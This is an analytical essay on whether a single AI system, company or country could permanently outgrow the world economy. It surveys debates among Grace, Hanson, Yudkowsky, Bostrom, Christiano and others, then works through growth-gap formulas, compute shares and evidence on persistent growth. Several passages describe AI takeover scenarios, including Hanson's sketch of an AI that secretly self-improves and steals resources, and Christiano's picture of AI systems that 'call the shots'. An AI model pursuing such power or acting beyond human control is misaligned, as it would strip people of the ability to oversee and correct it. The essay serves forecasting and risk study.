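# Could one AI or group permanently outgrow the rest of the world?

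## What it would mean for one AI to overtake the world

In 2009 Katja Grace, who later led the research group AI Impacts, asked whether a machine that improves its own intelligence could "permanently overtake the rest of the world economy in accumulating capability". She had just attended the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, whose organisers feared that an AI above human level would keep improving itself until it took over the world. They also feared that it would then destroy most of what people value, because its makers had accidentally given it the wrong goals. Grace doubted both claims. Her question is about the first, whether one AI, or one group using it, could get that far ahead, whatever it did next.

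Capability here means the power to get things done. Nobody can measure it directly, so people use partial measures such as economic output, research capacity, computing power and physical capital (factories, machines, power stations). A group's share is its fraction of the world total on the chosen measure. To overtake the world, a group has to accumulate capability faster than everyone else combined and end up with more than they have.

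People often overlook the words "everyone else combined". Suppose a company has 4% of the world's research capacity and its nearest rival has 2%. The company has twice its rival's capacity, but the rest of the world together has 24 times the company's. If the company tripled its capacity overnight while everyone else's stayed the same, its share would rise to about 11%. People who make this mistake usually compare the leader with the runner-up, in claims such as "two years ahead", "twice the market share" or "top of every benchmark". Such claims can be true of a company that has only a small share of the world's total.

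The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He gave the estimate in a guest passage for *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In the comments he added that even this gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. A billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is $10 trillion, about an eighth of the nearly $80 trillion the world economy was then producing each year.

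### The local intelligence explosion

AI might produce such a gain through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which more capable AI improves AI faster, which yields still more capable AI. Milder feedback loops of this kind are common. For example, people use existing concepts and tools to devise better ones. Grace thought AI systems would probably improve their own designs in the same way, but she doubted that the effect would be big enough to put one group far ahead of everyone else.

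The economist Robin Hanson has long raised the same doubt, focusing on whether an explosion would be "local", meaning that it happens inside one group. In a 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he accepted that smarter machines might greatly raise the growth rate of the whole economy, and that the growth might be uneven. But he found it hard to accept that a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could, within weeks, turn a machine that usually loses to one person with ordinary tools into one that easily takes over the world. If better software helps everyone write better software to about the same degree, the feedback can be enormous without giving any project an edge over the others.

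Hanson was answering Bostrom, who had drawn the path of such a project as a rising curve with three marks on it. At the "human baseline", the system matches one adult with the usual information and tools. At the "crossover", the system starts to do most of the work of improving itself. At the "civilization baseline", it equals the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Bostrom thought the climb, which people in the field call the takeoff, would more likely take minutes to years than decades or centuries. Hanson noticed that the baselines on the chart are flat, which means the rest of the world hardly improves while the project climbs. He asked how the project could keep its discoveries to itself and out-innovate everyone else combined, as it would have to for this to happen.

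Hanson had set up this puzzle six years earlier without mentioning AI. In the opening post of a long exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists reading a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has picked out a set of tools that help to improve one another. Tool A is useful for redesigning tool B, B for C, and C for A. Such loops are ordinary, and when they are short and strong, the tools in them can improve quickly together for a while. Hanson calls these bursts of improvement "storms" and counts at most three in history that lasted long enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

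UberTool plans to start another one in private. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It will continue until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. The potential gain is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing. Hanson asked what evidence would convince an investor that the company had even that chance.

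Yudkowsky replied that the company would have to do something on the scale of the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, and that farming set the bar too low. Hanson then offered Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as a test case. In the 1960s Engelbart led a skilled team that built computer tools to help it build better tools, and in 1968 it showed the public hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its failure shows that an early grasp of a powerful, self-improving technology is not enough to overtake the world, though it doesn't show that every UberTool would fail. Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, since better tools did little to improve the minds using them.

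Hanson described the AI version in full in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. A small team with one AI system and tiny resources by global standards finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, which quickly leads to several related ones, and the team keeps them all secret. The AI becomes better than the rest of the world put together, including all the other AIs, at some combination of stealing resources and making itself smarter. It uses its gains to get more resources until it is more powerful than the whole remaining economy, and the entire process takes "days to months". Hanson thought this looked like the plot of a super-villain comic. His description is still useful because it sets out what would have to be true: a tiny start, a very large discovery, secrecy, and speed. Including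 theft also matters because a group can raise its share by taking what others have made, without producing more than they do.

### Power without growth, and growth without power

Bostrom calls what the winner would have a decisive strategic advantage. He defined it as a superiority, in technology and in other respects, great enough for a group to achieve "complete world domination". A group could have this advantage without using it. If the group did use it, Bostrom thought the result might be a singleton, a single decision-making body at the top of the world, strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. Whether a technology gives its owner this advantage also depends on the era. A technology that would have allowed its owner to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism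 Forum's wiki.

A group could have this advantage without overtaking the world, or overtake the world without having it. One participant in Grace's reading group proposed the United States in 1945 as a near example of the first case. For a short time it alone had atomic bombs, and it might have used the few it had against Soviet cities and built more while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another participant disagreed because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that the United States was a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found such a conquest hard. It remains uncertain what a few bombs could have achieved, but a country could have a monopoly on such a weapon while producing much less than half of world output. Christiano's recent account of an AI takeover also doesn't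 require the AI systems to have outgrown the economy first. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports Christiano's definition from a lecture in Toronto: AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a simple model of how a project could get ahead of each of its rivals while innovating more slowly than all of them together. Every project can use its own secret discoveries plus whatever anyone has published. Suppose nine rivals each make ten discoveries a year, publishing five and keeping five secret, while the leader makes twelve and publishes none. After a year, each rival can use 50 discoveries (the 45 published ones and its own five secret ones), and the leader can use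 57. The rivals have made 90 between them and could overwhelm the leader by pooling everything, but as long as they keep secrets from one another, its lead over each of them grows by seven a year. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a key argument of the post was flawed, and he offered an improved version. The arithmetic still holds under its assumptions, but a lead over each rival separately is less than overtaking the world.

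In the opposite case, the world economy grows explosively but nobody pulls ahead. If the output of every company and country rises tenfold in a few years, a company that began with 2% of the total still has 2%. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought sketches how something close to this could happen. In his scenario, American companies lead in AI and sell its services abroad, and their systems instruct German workers on how to convert existing German factories to make robots. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany. Most of the new machines would be outside the United States, even though it made the crucial invention.

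Overtaking the world would not guarantee domination. Davidson treats it as a possible way to gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Responding to a similar suggestion in 2014, Christiano wrote that other powers would be more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force than to let the firm steal theirs.

### Who the contender might be

AI as a whole could outgrow the rest of us without any single AI doing so. It therefore matters to specify at the start which AI or group is meant, and to keep to that meaning throughout.

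In Hanson's scenario, the contender is a single AI system that starts from almost nothing. It is less clear whether many copies of one AI would count as a single contender. Grace pointed out that all the copies of a program might together be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts, yet not act as one party because different people control them. If the developer sold versions adapted to each customer's goals, for example, the AI would spread across the world while working for much of society. Kokotajlo thinks the possibility that copies act together is more pressing. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run one to three top systems in a million copies, "basically 10 minds" get to decide almost everything. The two scenarios differ on whether copies share goals and act on them together or follow whoever instructs them.

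A contender's share of the world's mental work depends heavily on who directs the copies of its model. Suppose AI systems do 90% of that work and one company's model accounts for half of the AI total. If the model's copies act as a unit, the contender's share is 45%. If customers direct four-fifths of the copies for their own purposes, the company commands only 9%. Treating the full 90% as one contender's share would overstate it by a factor of two in the first case and ten in the second.

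A company starts with a tiny share of the physical economy. Forethought estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so a company that acquired $1 trillion of it would hold 0.25%. But a company is better coordinated than a country and could more easily refuse sales that would help others catch up. Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that a company would outgrow the world. Far fewer people may control the company than work for it. Bostrom also drew this distinction, noting that a large project can be controlled by a handful of managers or by a government that has taken it over.

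Countries start much closer to half of world output. The United States produces roughly 25%, and together with its allies it already produces more than half. Since such a bloc could pass half without any AI, "more than everyone else combined" is a weak standard for it unless it goes on to leave the others far behind. Size also creates problems, because competing firms within a country want to sell abroad and allies have their own interests. Small countries are not clearly ruled out. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that even a small nation could do it with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

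### Positions and tests

Yudkowsky and Bostrom have argued that a single winner is a serious possibility, while Hanson and Grace have argued that it is unlikely. Christiano became the best-known defender of gradual change. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Change that is gradual in this sense can still be fast and dangerous. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from November (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and put the risk of AI takeover over that year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

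Kokotajlo and Davidson hold intermediate views. Kokotajlo granted in 2019 that AI might spread as the Industrial Revolution did, only 10 to 100 times faster, but still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over. Davidson thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. The belief in a single winner has also spread well beyond the people who first held it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "dominance doctrine" and traces it through statements by AI executives and security strategists, many of whom expect any early lead in automated AI research to widen until nobody can close it.

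Anyone who says that a particular AI, company or country will overtake the world owes an answer to eight questions:

1. How much faster than the rest of the world would it have to grow, and for how long, given its present share?
2. What would keep it growing faster year after year? Grace argued that luck could not, and that the cause would have to be something nobody else had.
3. Has any earlier invention put one group so far ahead?
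4. Can AI research speed itself up without ever more people, chips and money from outside?
5. How long would rivals take to reach the point where the leader is now, by their own work or by copying?
6. What would the group still need from the people it was outgrowing?
7. What could governments and rivals do once they noticed?
8. Would the lead last after the burst of growth was over?

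## How much faster the group would have to grow

A group with a small share can overtake everyone else only by growing faster than they do. How long that takes depends on its present share, s, and on its growth gap, d, which is its growth rate minus the growth rate of the rest of the world. Everyone else holds 1 − s, so the group has to multiply its size relative to theirs by (1 − s)/s before the two are equal. With a constant growth gap, its relative size multiplies by e^(dT) over T years, where e is about 2.718. Setting these equal gives

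T = ln((1 − s)/s) / d

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The growth rates have to be continuous rates, meaning the natural logarithm of the factor by which something multiplies in a year. For slow growth, the continuous rate is almost the same as the annual rate (5% a year becomes 4.9%), but doubling every year is a continuous rate of 69%, not 100%. If the group's continuous rate is 100 percentage points higher than everyone else's, the group becomes 2.7 times larger relative to them each year.

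Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, or $68 billion at a yearly rate (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). World output for 2026 is about $128 trillion on the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts (Voronoi, *The $128 Trillion Global Economy*, 2026). Anthropic's share on this measure is therefore about 0.05%, and it would have to grow about 1,900-fold relative to everyone else. Dividing the natural logarithm of 1,900, about 7.5, by the yearly growth gap gives the time this would take, which is about 150 years with a gap of 5 percentage points, 38 years with 20 points, and seven and a half years with 100 points.

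The time the company needs depends on the logarithm of its share, so an error in the share has a limited effect. If the true share were half as large, the company would need about eight more months at a growth gap of 100 percentage points, but halving the gap would double the time. Most of the effort should therefore go into estimating the gap and how long it could last.

A small share is also weak evidence that a group will stay small. If Anthropic's growth rate were 100 percentage points higher than the rest of the world's, it would still have only about 7% of the total after five years. It would reach 50% two and a half years later and 90% about two years after that.

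### Extrapolating a burst of growth

The most common mistake is to take a company's latest growth rate and assume it will continue. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Four such quarters in a row would multiply it by 4.7, which is a continuous growth rate of 154% a year. World output rose from roughly $108 trillion in 2023 to $128 trillion in 2026, or nearly 6% a year. The gap between the two growth rates would be about 148 percentage points, and Anthropic would overtake the rest of the world in about five years, late in 2031. Its revenue would then be about $170 trillion a year, more than the whole world produces now.

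(The IMF's headline forecast of 3.1% growth for 2026, reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), leaves out inflation, while Anthropic's revenue figures include it. Mixing the two moves the date by only a month here. For a country with a growth gap of two or three points, it could account for the whole gap.)

The five-year estimate means little, because it depends heavily on which quarter's growth is extrapolated. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. At that rate, the company would overtake the world around the start of 2028. The second quarter's growth of 144% gives a date in the autumn of 2028, and the third quarter's 47% gives late 2031, almost four years later than the first quarter's figures did.

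One could just as well assume that the slowdown will continue. On the continuous scale, the growth rate in the third quarter was about 43% of the rate in the second. If each later quarter's rate were the same fraction of the one before, Anthropic's revenue would level off at about $91 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output. Two quarters are far too few to support either projection.

Revenue also overstates the company's share of world output, because world output counts only value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for the things it uses up. Otherwise the same computing would count twice, once when a cloud company rents it to Anthropic and again when Anthropic sells its service. Nolan reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter, more than the company's revenue, and the company blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive computing power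 bought at short notice. If payments to other firms take 70% of revenue, value added is about $20 billion a year and the share falls to 0.016%. At a gap of 100 points, the time needed then rises from 7.5 years to 8.7.

Revenue can understate capability too. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million, but customers who pay less can still get the same work. A group also earns no revenue from what it makes for its own use. In the 2014 discussion led by Grace, a commenter called diegocaleiro gave the example of a person who becomes 10,000 times better at building houses but builds only one, for themselves, which would hardly change the local economy. An AI company that kept its best system for its own research, as Hanson's UberTool planned to do with its tools, could look small by revenue while its capability grew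 quickly.

### Growth from a small base

Small companies and poor countries can grow very fast because they are growing into room that already exists in the world economy. The LessWrong user ESRogs, in *All of ESRogs's Comments + Replies*, agreed that small differences in growth rates matter a great deal if they last, but doubted that anyone could keep them up for long. The "Asian Tigers" (Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan) outgrew the world in the later twentieth century while they were catching up with rich countries. Once their output per person came close to that of rich countries, their growth slowed to similar rates.

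Tesla was the other example. Its revenue had grown by an average of 50% a year for ten years, starting from a tiny fraction of the world's car sales, and ESRogs expected something close to that for another five to ten years. Ten more years at 50% would have multiplied its sales by 58. In 2023 Tesla cut its prices and still grew by less than 50%. ESRogs had been looking for the limit to Tesla's growth but had overestimated it, and conceded that a more sceptical commenter had been closer to the truth.

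ESRogs gave a reason why the ceiling might apply generally. Growth is much easier with trade, and if trading partners split the gains evenly, the rest of the world gains as many dollars from each trade as the group does. The dollar difference between them never shrinks, so the group's share can approach half but never reach it. This argument depends on the even split, and a seller with no competitors might keep most of the gains.

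An AI company's room to grow depends on the size of the market it is expanding into. If Anthropic were only taking business from other software firms, it would run out of room long before it approached half of world output. If AI systems could do most human work, the company would have far more room to grow, but it would still have to stop rivals from taking that work.

### Computing power and other measures

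The leading AI companies have much larger shares of the world's AI computing power than of its economic output. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was probably using at least a million. The worldwide total was about 16 million, which gives OpenAI about 11% and Anthropic about 6%. Anthropic's share of computing power was more than a hundred times its share of world output.

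The rest of the world's computing power is also growing much faster than its output. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, but the world's stock tripled in 2025. The gap between those growth rates is the natural logarithm of 4/3, or about 29 points. If a company's revenue grew fourfold a year while world output grew slowly, the gap would be more than 130 points. If Anthropic quadrupled its computing power every year while everyone else tripled theirs, it would need about nine years to go from 6% to half of the world's total.

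Epoch AI worked a similar example for Anthropic and OpenAI together, in which the two start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. The formula above gives only 51%, because it compares the two companies' growth with everyone else's, while Epoch AI compared it with growth in the world total, which includes them. For the total to no more than triple each year, everyone else's growth would have to fall from 2.75-fold in the first year to about 1.3-fold in the fifth. After a sixth year, the two companies would have more than 100% of the total, which is impossible. The choice of comparison makes no practical difference for a company with 0.05% of the total, but it matters a lot at 20%.

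Epoch AI offered the example as a naive illustration, then considered what happens once the leading companies use most of the world's AI computing power. At that point, they can grow only as fast as the industry can build more. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Fourfold growth would then require that spending to more than double every year. Even doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $64 trillion in 2033, half of everything the world now produces. Epoch AI concluded that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

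Using computing power is different from owning it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* lists Google as the largest owner, with about 25% of the world's AI computing power. But Google rents much of that to outside customers and uses more for things like recommending videos, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, can probably use slightly less than half. Saying that Google DeepMind has a quarter of the world's AI computing power would overstate its share by a factor of two or more.

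The five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 63% at the start of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. They are already past half, but they compete with one another, so their combined share is little evidence about any single contender. The figures still illustrate how to calculate a growth gap from shares alone. The gap is the change in ln(s/(1 − s)) between the two dates, where s is the group's share, divided by the number of years. For these companies it was about 21 points a year.

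Research capacity is harder to count. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the number of people working on frontier AI research at probably under 10,000. A company with 1,000 of them would have at least 10% of that workforce, though frontier AI research is a very small part of all the research in the world. The same article estimates that if AI models became as capable as a competent engineer, existing data centres could do the work of millions of engineers. A company's share of AI research would then depend mostly on its share of computing power and the quality of its models. If it had 10% of the researchers but only 6% of the computing power, its share could fall even as its research output rose enormously.

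The AI companies also have a tiny share of the world's physical capital, which Forethought estimates at $400 trillion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. If it had spent all of that on factories and machines, it would have owned about 0.04% of the total. Countries start with much larger shares, measured by output. The United States produces $32.6 trillion, just over 25% of world output, and China produces $21.6 trillion, about 17%. These figures, from Voronoi, use market exchange rates, so a rise in a country's currency can increase its share without any extra production.

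| Contender and measure | Starting share | Time to half, 5-point gap | Time to half, 100-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, physical capital it could buy | 0.04% | 158 years | 7.9 years |
| Anthropic, revenue against world output | 0.05% | 151 years | 7.5 years |
| Anthropic, AI computing power used | 6% | 54 years | 2.7 years |
| Company with 1,000 of 10,000 frontier AI researchers | 10% | 44 years | 2.2 years |
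| China, output | 17% | 32 years | 1.6 years |
| Google, AI computing power owned | 25% | 22 years | 1.1 years |
| United States, output | 25% | 21 years | 1.1 years |

For a country, the best measures are output and physical capital, since a country can tax or direct much of what happens inside its borders. For a company that sells AI services widely, value added is better than revenue. Neither works well for a company that keeps its best systems to itself, and the computing power and research staff it uses are better measures. For a single AI system running as many copies, the best measure is the computing power of the copies that act together, excluding those that work for customers.

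Measuring a group by the resource in which it starts with the largest share can easily overstate its general capability. A company with half of the world's AI computing power would have half of an industry that currently receives new investment equal to about 1% of world output. That would amount to overtaking the rest of the world only if AI systems were already doing most of the world's useful work.

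### The 10,000-fold gain

The same calculation applies to the 10,000-fold gain that Christiano thought a billion-dollar team would need. To match everyone else, a group with a starting share s of world output needs a gain of (1 − s)/s, however long it takes. If the team's output was worth its budget, it needed a gain of almost 80,000-fold in 2014 and would need 128,000-fold in the economy of 2026. With a growth gap of 100 points, the 128,000-fold gain would take nearly 12 years.

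Diegocaleiro thought 10,000-fold was already "too strong" a requirement, because a project might dominate the world with much less than half of the world's output, for example by outmatching its armies. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Even if a group could dominate with a smaller gain, it would still need the full (1 − s)/s to outgrow everyone else.

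Christiano did think there was a more realistic way for a small company to get there, which was for the things it already had to become much more valuable. Suppose that AI research capacity went quickly from being a small part of the world's resources to being most of them. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources "could find itself with 90%". Growing that much at a gap of 100 points would take more than 11 years. The formula misses this possibility because it assumes that the measure keeps its meaning and that the growth gap stays constant. (It also leaves out superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.)

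He considered such a revaluation unlikely, partly because it would have to take other people by surprise. If they expected AI research to become that valuable, they would invest in it beforehand, and the company would not end up owning most of it. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, so many people evidently do expect AI research to become more valuable, though perhaps not by nearly as much.

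## Why sustained faster growth needs a shared cause

Whether a company with 0.05% of world output needs seven and a half years to overtake everyone else or 150, something has to keep it growing faster year after year. Grace's argument about what that could be has five steps:

1. To become more powerful than everyone else, a group has to get far ahead of them at some point.
2. It can do so through one big jump in progress, or through slightly faster growth over a long time.
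3. Slightly faster growth over a long time is "staggeringly unlikely to happen by chance". The group's good years must therefore have a cause in common.
4. Anything that keeps a group growing faster for long enough to take over the world is a major innovation, and nobody else can have anything close to it.
5. Getting such an innovation when nobody else has one is itself a big jump, so overtaking the world takes a big jump either way.

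In step 3, the group's good years have a cause in common. Its rivals must lack that cause, or they would grow just as fast. Step 2 leaves out a large growth gap that lasts for a few years, which is what many people expect from an intelligence explosion. This matters little, because a run of very good years also needs an explanation.

### What luck can do

Suppose a company's growth gap varies randomly around zero, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 5 percentage points, and one year's gap has no effect on the next. Good and bad years mostly cancel out, so the spread of the accumulated lead grows only with the square root of time. After 100 years, that spread is ten times 5 points, or 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The company needs a lead of 7.5, which is 15 times the spread, and the chance of reaching it by luck is less than one in 10^50.

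A steady cause builds a lead much faster than luck does because its effects add up in proportion to time. A constant gap of 5 percentage points produces a lead of 7.5 in 150 years. With luck alone, the spread would take 22,500 years to become even that large.

These figures depend heavily on the 5-point spread, and companies' growth varies much more than that. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) covers companies listed in the United States between 1951 and 1998. In an average year, sales per share fell by 13% for a company at the 10th percentile and rose by 39% for one at the 90th, which corresponds to a spread of roughly 18 points. With that spread, the company's chance of producing more than half of world output after a century rises to about one in 70,000.

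Suppose a group has no expected advantage, meaning that its share of the world total next year, averaged over all possible outcomes, is no larger than its share now. Its chance of ever reaching half of the total is then at most twice its present share, however volatile growth is. For the company with 0.05%, that limit is about 0.1%.

The reason is the same as for a fair bet. Suppose the group stops playing as soon as it reaches half, which happens with probability p. Those outcomes add at least p × ½ to its average final share, and the others add at least zero. The average cannot exceed s, so p cannot exceed 2s. About 1,900 companies of this size would make up the whole world economy, and on average no more than two of them would ever reach half.

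The limit is much higher for large groups. It is 12% for a group that starts with 6% of the total, and 50% for the United States, which has a quarter of world output. If the American growth gap varied by 5 points a year, the country would have about a 3% chance of reaching half of world output by luck within a century. "Staggeringly unlikely" is therefore right for a small company but too strong for a very large country.

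People can easily give a group an expected advantage without noticing. Suppose a company with 1% of the total is equally likely to double or halve in size relative to everyone else. Its average growth gap is zero on the logarithmic scale, but its share next year averages about 1.24%. This mistake matters little when the spread is 5 points, but when the spread is 30 points, assuming an average gap of zero gives our company with 0.05% a 0.6% chance of holding more than half of the total after a century, about six times the limit.

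The calculation wrongly compares the company with a typical rival, when the company has to outgrow all its rivals combined. If every company's growth is this volatile, the luckiest ones become very large and pull up the total. In a large population with a spread of 30 points, the total grows about 4.5 points a year faster than the typical company, so a company can keep pace with its typical rival and still lose ground to the rest of the world.

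Fargione, Lehman and Polasky (2011), in *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth*, simulated 100,000 entrepreneurs who started with equal talent and equal capital and earned random returns each year. A tiny fraction of them came to own almost everything, whether the economy as a whole was growing or shrinking. In one case, the richest 1% went from 40% of the wealth to 90% in a hundred years. (The paper gives the variance of the yearly returns in that case as 0.3, but the dates fit a standard deviation of 0.3, or 30 points.)

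*Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth* (Fernholz and Fernholz, 2014) proves a similar result for households that live forever and are equally patient and able. Luck alone eventually leaves virtually all the wealth with one household, unless something redistributes it. Redistribution here includes anything that holds back large fortunes proportionally more than small ones, such as taxes or the way families pass on their wealth.

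Both results are compatible with the limit of 2s. Someone wins if the game of luck goes on long enough, but any particular player is very unlikely to win. Each of the 100,000 entrepreneurs had at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever holding half of the wealth. With enough companies, some will have long runs of good years by luck alone, so it is a mistake to pick out the most successful company afterwards and treat its run as proof of a special cause. The run is much better evidence if somebody named the company, and the reason it would succeed, before the run began.

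Luck is also a poor explanation for the large companies that exist. In *On the Mechanics of Firm Growth*, Luttmer (2007) modelled an economy in which all firms have the same average growth rate and chance decides which become large. For the model to match the rate at which new American firms appear and the number that become very large, the median firm with more than 10,000 employees would have to be about 750 years old, but the actual median is about 75. In the published version of the paper, Luttmer (2011) explained that a few giants can take hundreds of years to emerge if a firm's growth results from many independent shocks.

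Luttmer solved the problem by letting new firms start with a high-quality "blueprint", a product or way of doing business that they can replicate. The blueprint makes a firm grow unusually fast until its advantage wears off. Chance may still decide which firm gets a good blueprint, so one stroke of luck can produce many years of fast growth. In Grace's terms, the blueprint is the shared cause of those years of growth.

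### Whether faster growth lasts

If lasting causes of faster growth were common, the groups that grew fastest in one period would usually do so again in the next. Economists have tested this with countries and companies. They often report the correlation between growth in one period and growth in the next, which is 1 if the first predicts the second perfectly and 0 if it doesn't help predict it.

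Easterly, Kremer and colleagues (1993), in *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, compared the growth of output per worker in 115 countries across the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. The correlation between growth in one decade and another was only 0.1 to 0.3. Botswana, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan accounted for about half of that correlation. For 23 countries with partial records going back to 1870, the correlation between one 30-year period and the next was also low, at 0.12.

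Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, repeated the exercise with newer data on output per person in up to 142 countries. The correlation between growth in one decade and growth in the next was 0.24 to 0.36. With two decades in between, the correlation was 0.15 in one comparison and slightly below zero in the other. Their best prediction was that a country that had grown unusually fast would keep about 30% of its advantage in the following decade.

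Countries with above-average growth kept about 44% of their advantage, while those with below-average growth kept only 7% of their disadvantage. Growth rates persisted less in larger countries than in smaller ones.

One can turn these percentages into a total lead. If a group's growth gap is g in the first period and it keeps a fraction k of the gap in each later period, its lead adds up to g/(1 − k). Suppose a country grows 7 points a year faster than the rest of the world for a decade, which gives it a lead of 0.7. If it keeps 30% of the gap each decade, its lead will never be more than 1.0, and it will become 2.7 times larger relative to everyone else. If it keeps 44%, it will become 3.5 times larger. China, with 17% of world output, would need to become almost five times larger. (This treats growth per person as growth in total output. A country whose population also grew faster than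 the world's would do better.)

Forecasters often ignore this fading. Pritchett and Summers mention that in 1961 Paul Samuelson's economics textbook put a substantial chance on the Soviet economy overtaking that of the United States by the 1980s. Until the end of the 1980s, many people expected Japan to keep outcompeting the world. If China had kept growing as it did from 2000 to 2010, its output would have reached $23.6 trillion by 2023, in 2013 dollars. According to Voronoi, it was still only $21.6 trillion in 2026, even before adjusting for 13 years of inflation. Pritchett and Summers's main regression had predicted $15.2 trillion for 2023.

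Small differences in growth rates sometimes last. Between 1870 and 1980, according to figures Pritchett quotes elsewhere, the United States grew by 1.84% a year, Britain by 1.24% and Japan by 2.64%. Over those 110 years, American income almost doubled relative to British income, and Japanese income grew about 2.4-fold relative to American income. These changes were enough to end Britain's economic lead, but they are tiny compared with the 1,900-fold gain that a company with 0.05% of world output would need.

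Companies' sales growth is more persistent than their profit growth. Chan and colleagues counted how many companies grew faster than the median company for several years in a row, and compared that number with what would be expected if each year were a coin toss.

| Years in a row above the median | Companies, by sales | Companies, by profit | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
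| 3 | 16.9% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Of 1,265 companies, eleven had above-median sales growth ten years in a row, when chance would have produced about one. For profit growth, the number was two. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can raise its sales by discounting steeply, while competition tends to erode unusually high profits. All these figures exclude companies that disappeared during the period, which probably makes growth look more persistent than it was.

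Overtaking the world also requires far more than growing faster than the median. A company on the edge of the fastest-growing 2% raised its sales by about 28% a year for ten years, while the median company raised its sales by 10% a year. Over the decade, the faster company's sales grew 4.3-fold relative to the median company's. It would have to keep up this pace for more than five decades to increase its relative sales 1,900-fold.

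A newer study, *Long-Term Firm Growth* (Dosi, Grazzi and colleagues, 2019), followed individual companies for much longer. It examined about 1,100 American manufacturers, each of which had been on the stock market for at least 30 years in a row. Some showed real persistence in their growth, but this was rare. Of the companies in the fastest-growing quarter of the group in one year, 37% were there again the next year and 30% were there three years later, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Growth was also uneven from year to year. On average, a company's best single year accounted for about 40% of its sales growth over 30 years.

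The evidence supports Grace's view that long runs of faster growth are unusual and need explaining. It is weaker evidence that they cannot happen, because all of it comes from economies in which people did the research and ideas spread between companies and countries. A lasting advantage also need not produce lasting faster growth, though people often assume it must. Easterly and colleagues found that the characteristics people usually credit for growth, such as education, were very stable, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between decades. Countries' incomes were stable too, with a correlation of 0.92 between 1960 and 1988. One explanation they offered is that a country's characteristics determine how rich it is relative to others, while worldwide technological change determines how fast they all grow. A company with better engineers might likewise stay 30% more productive than its rivals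 forever without getting further ahead.

### What the cause could be

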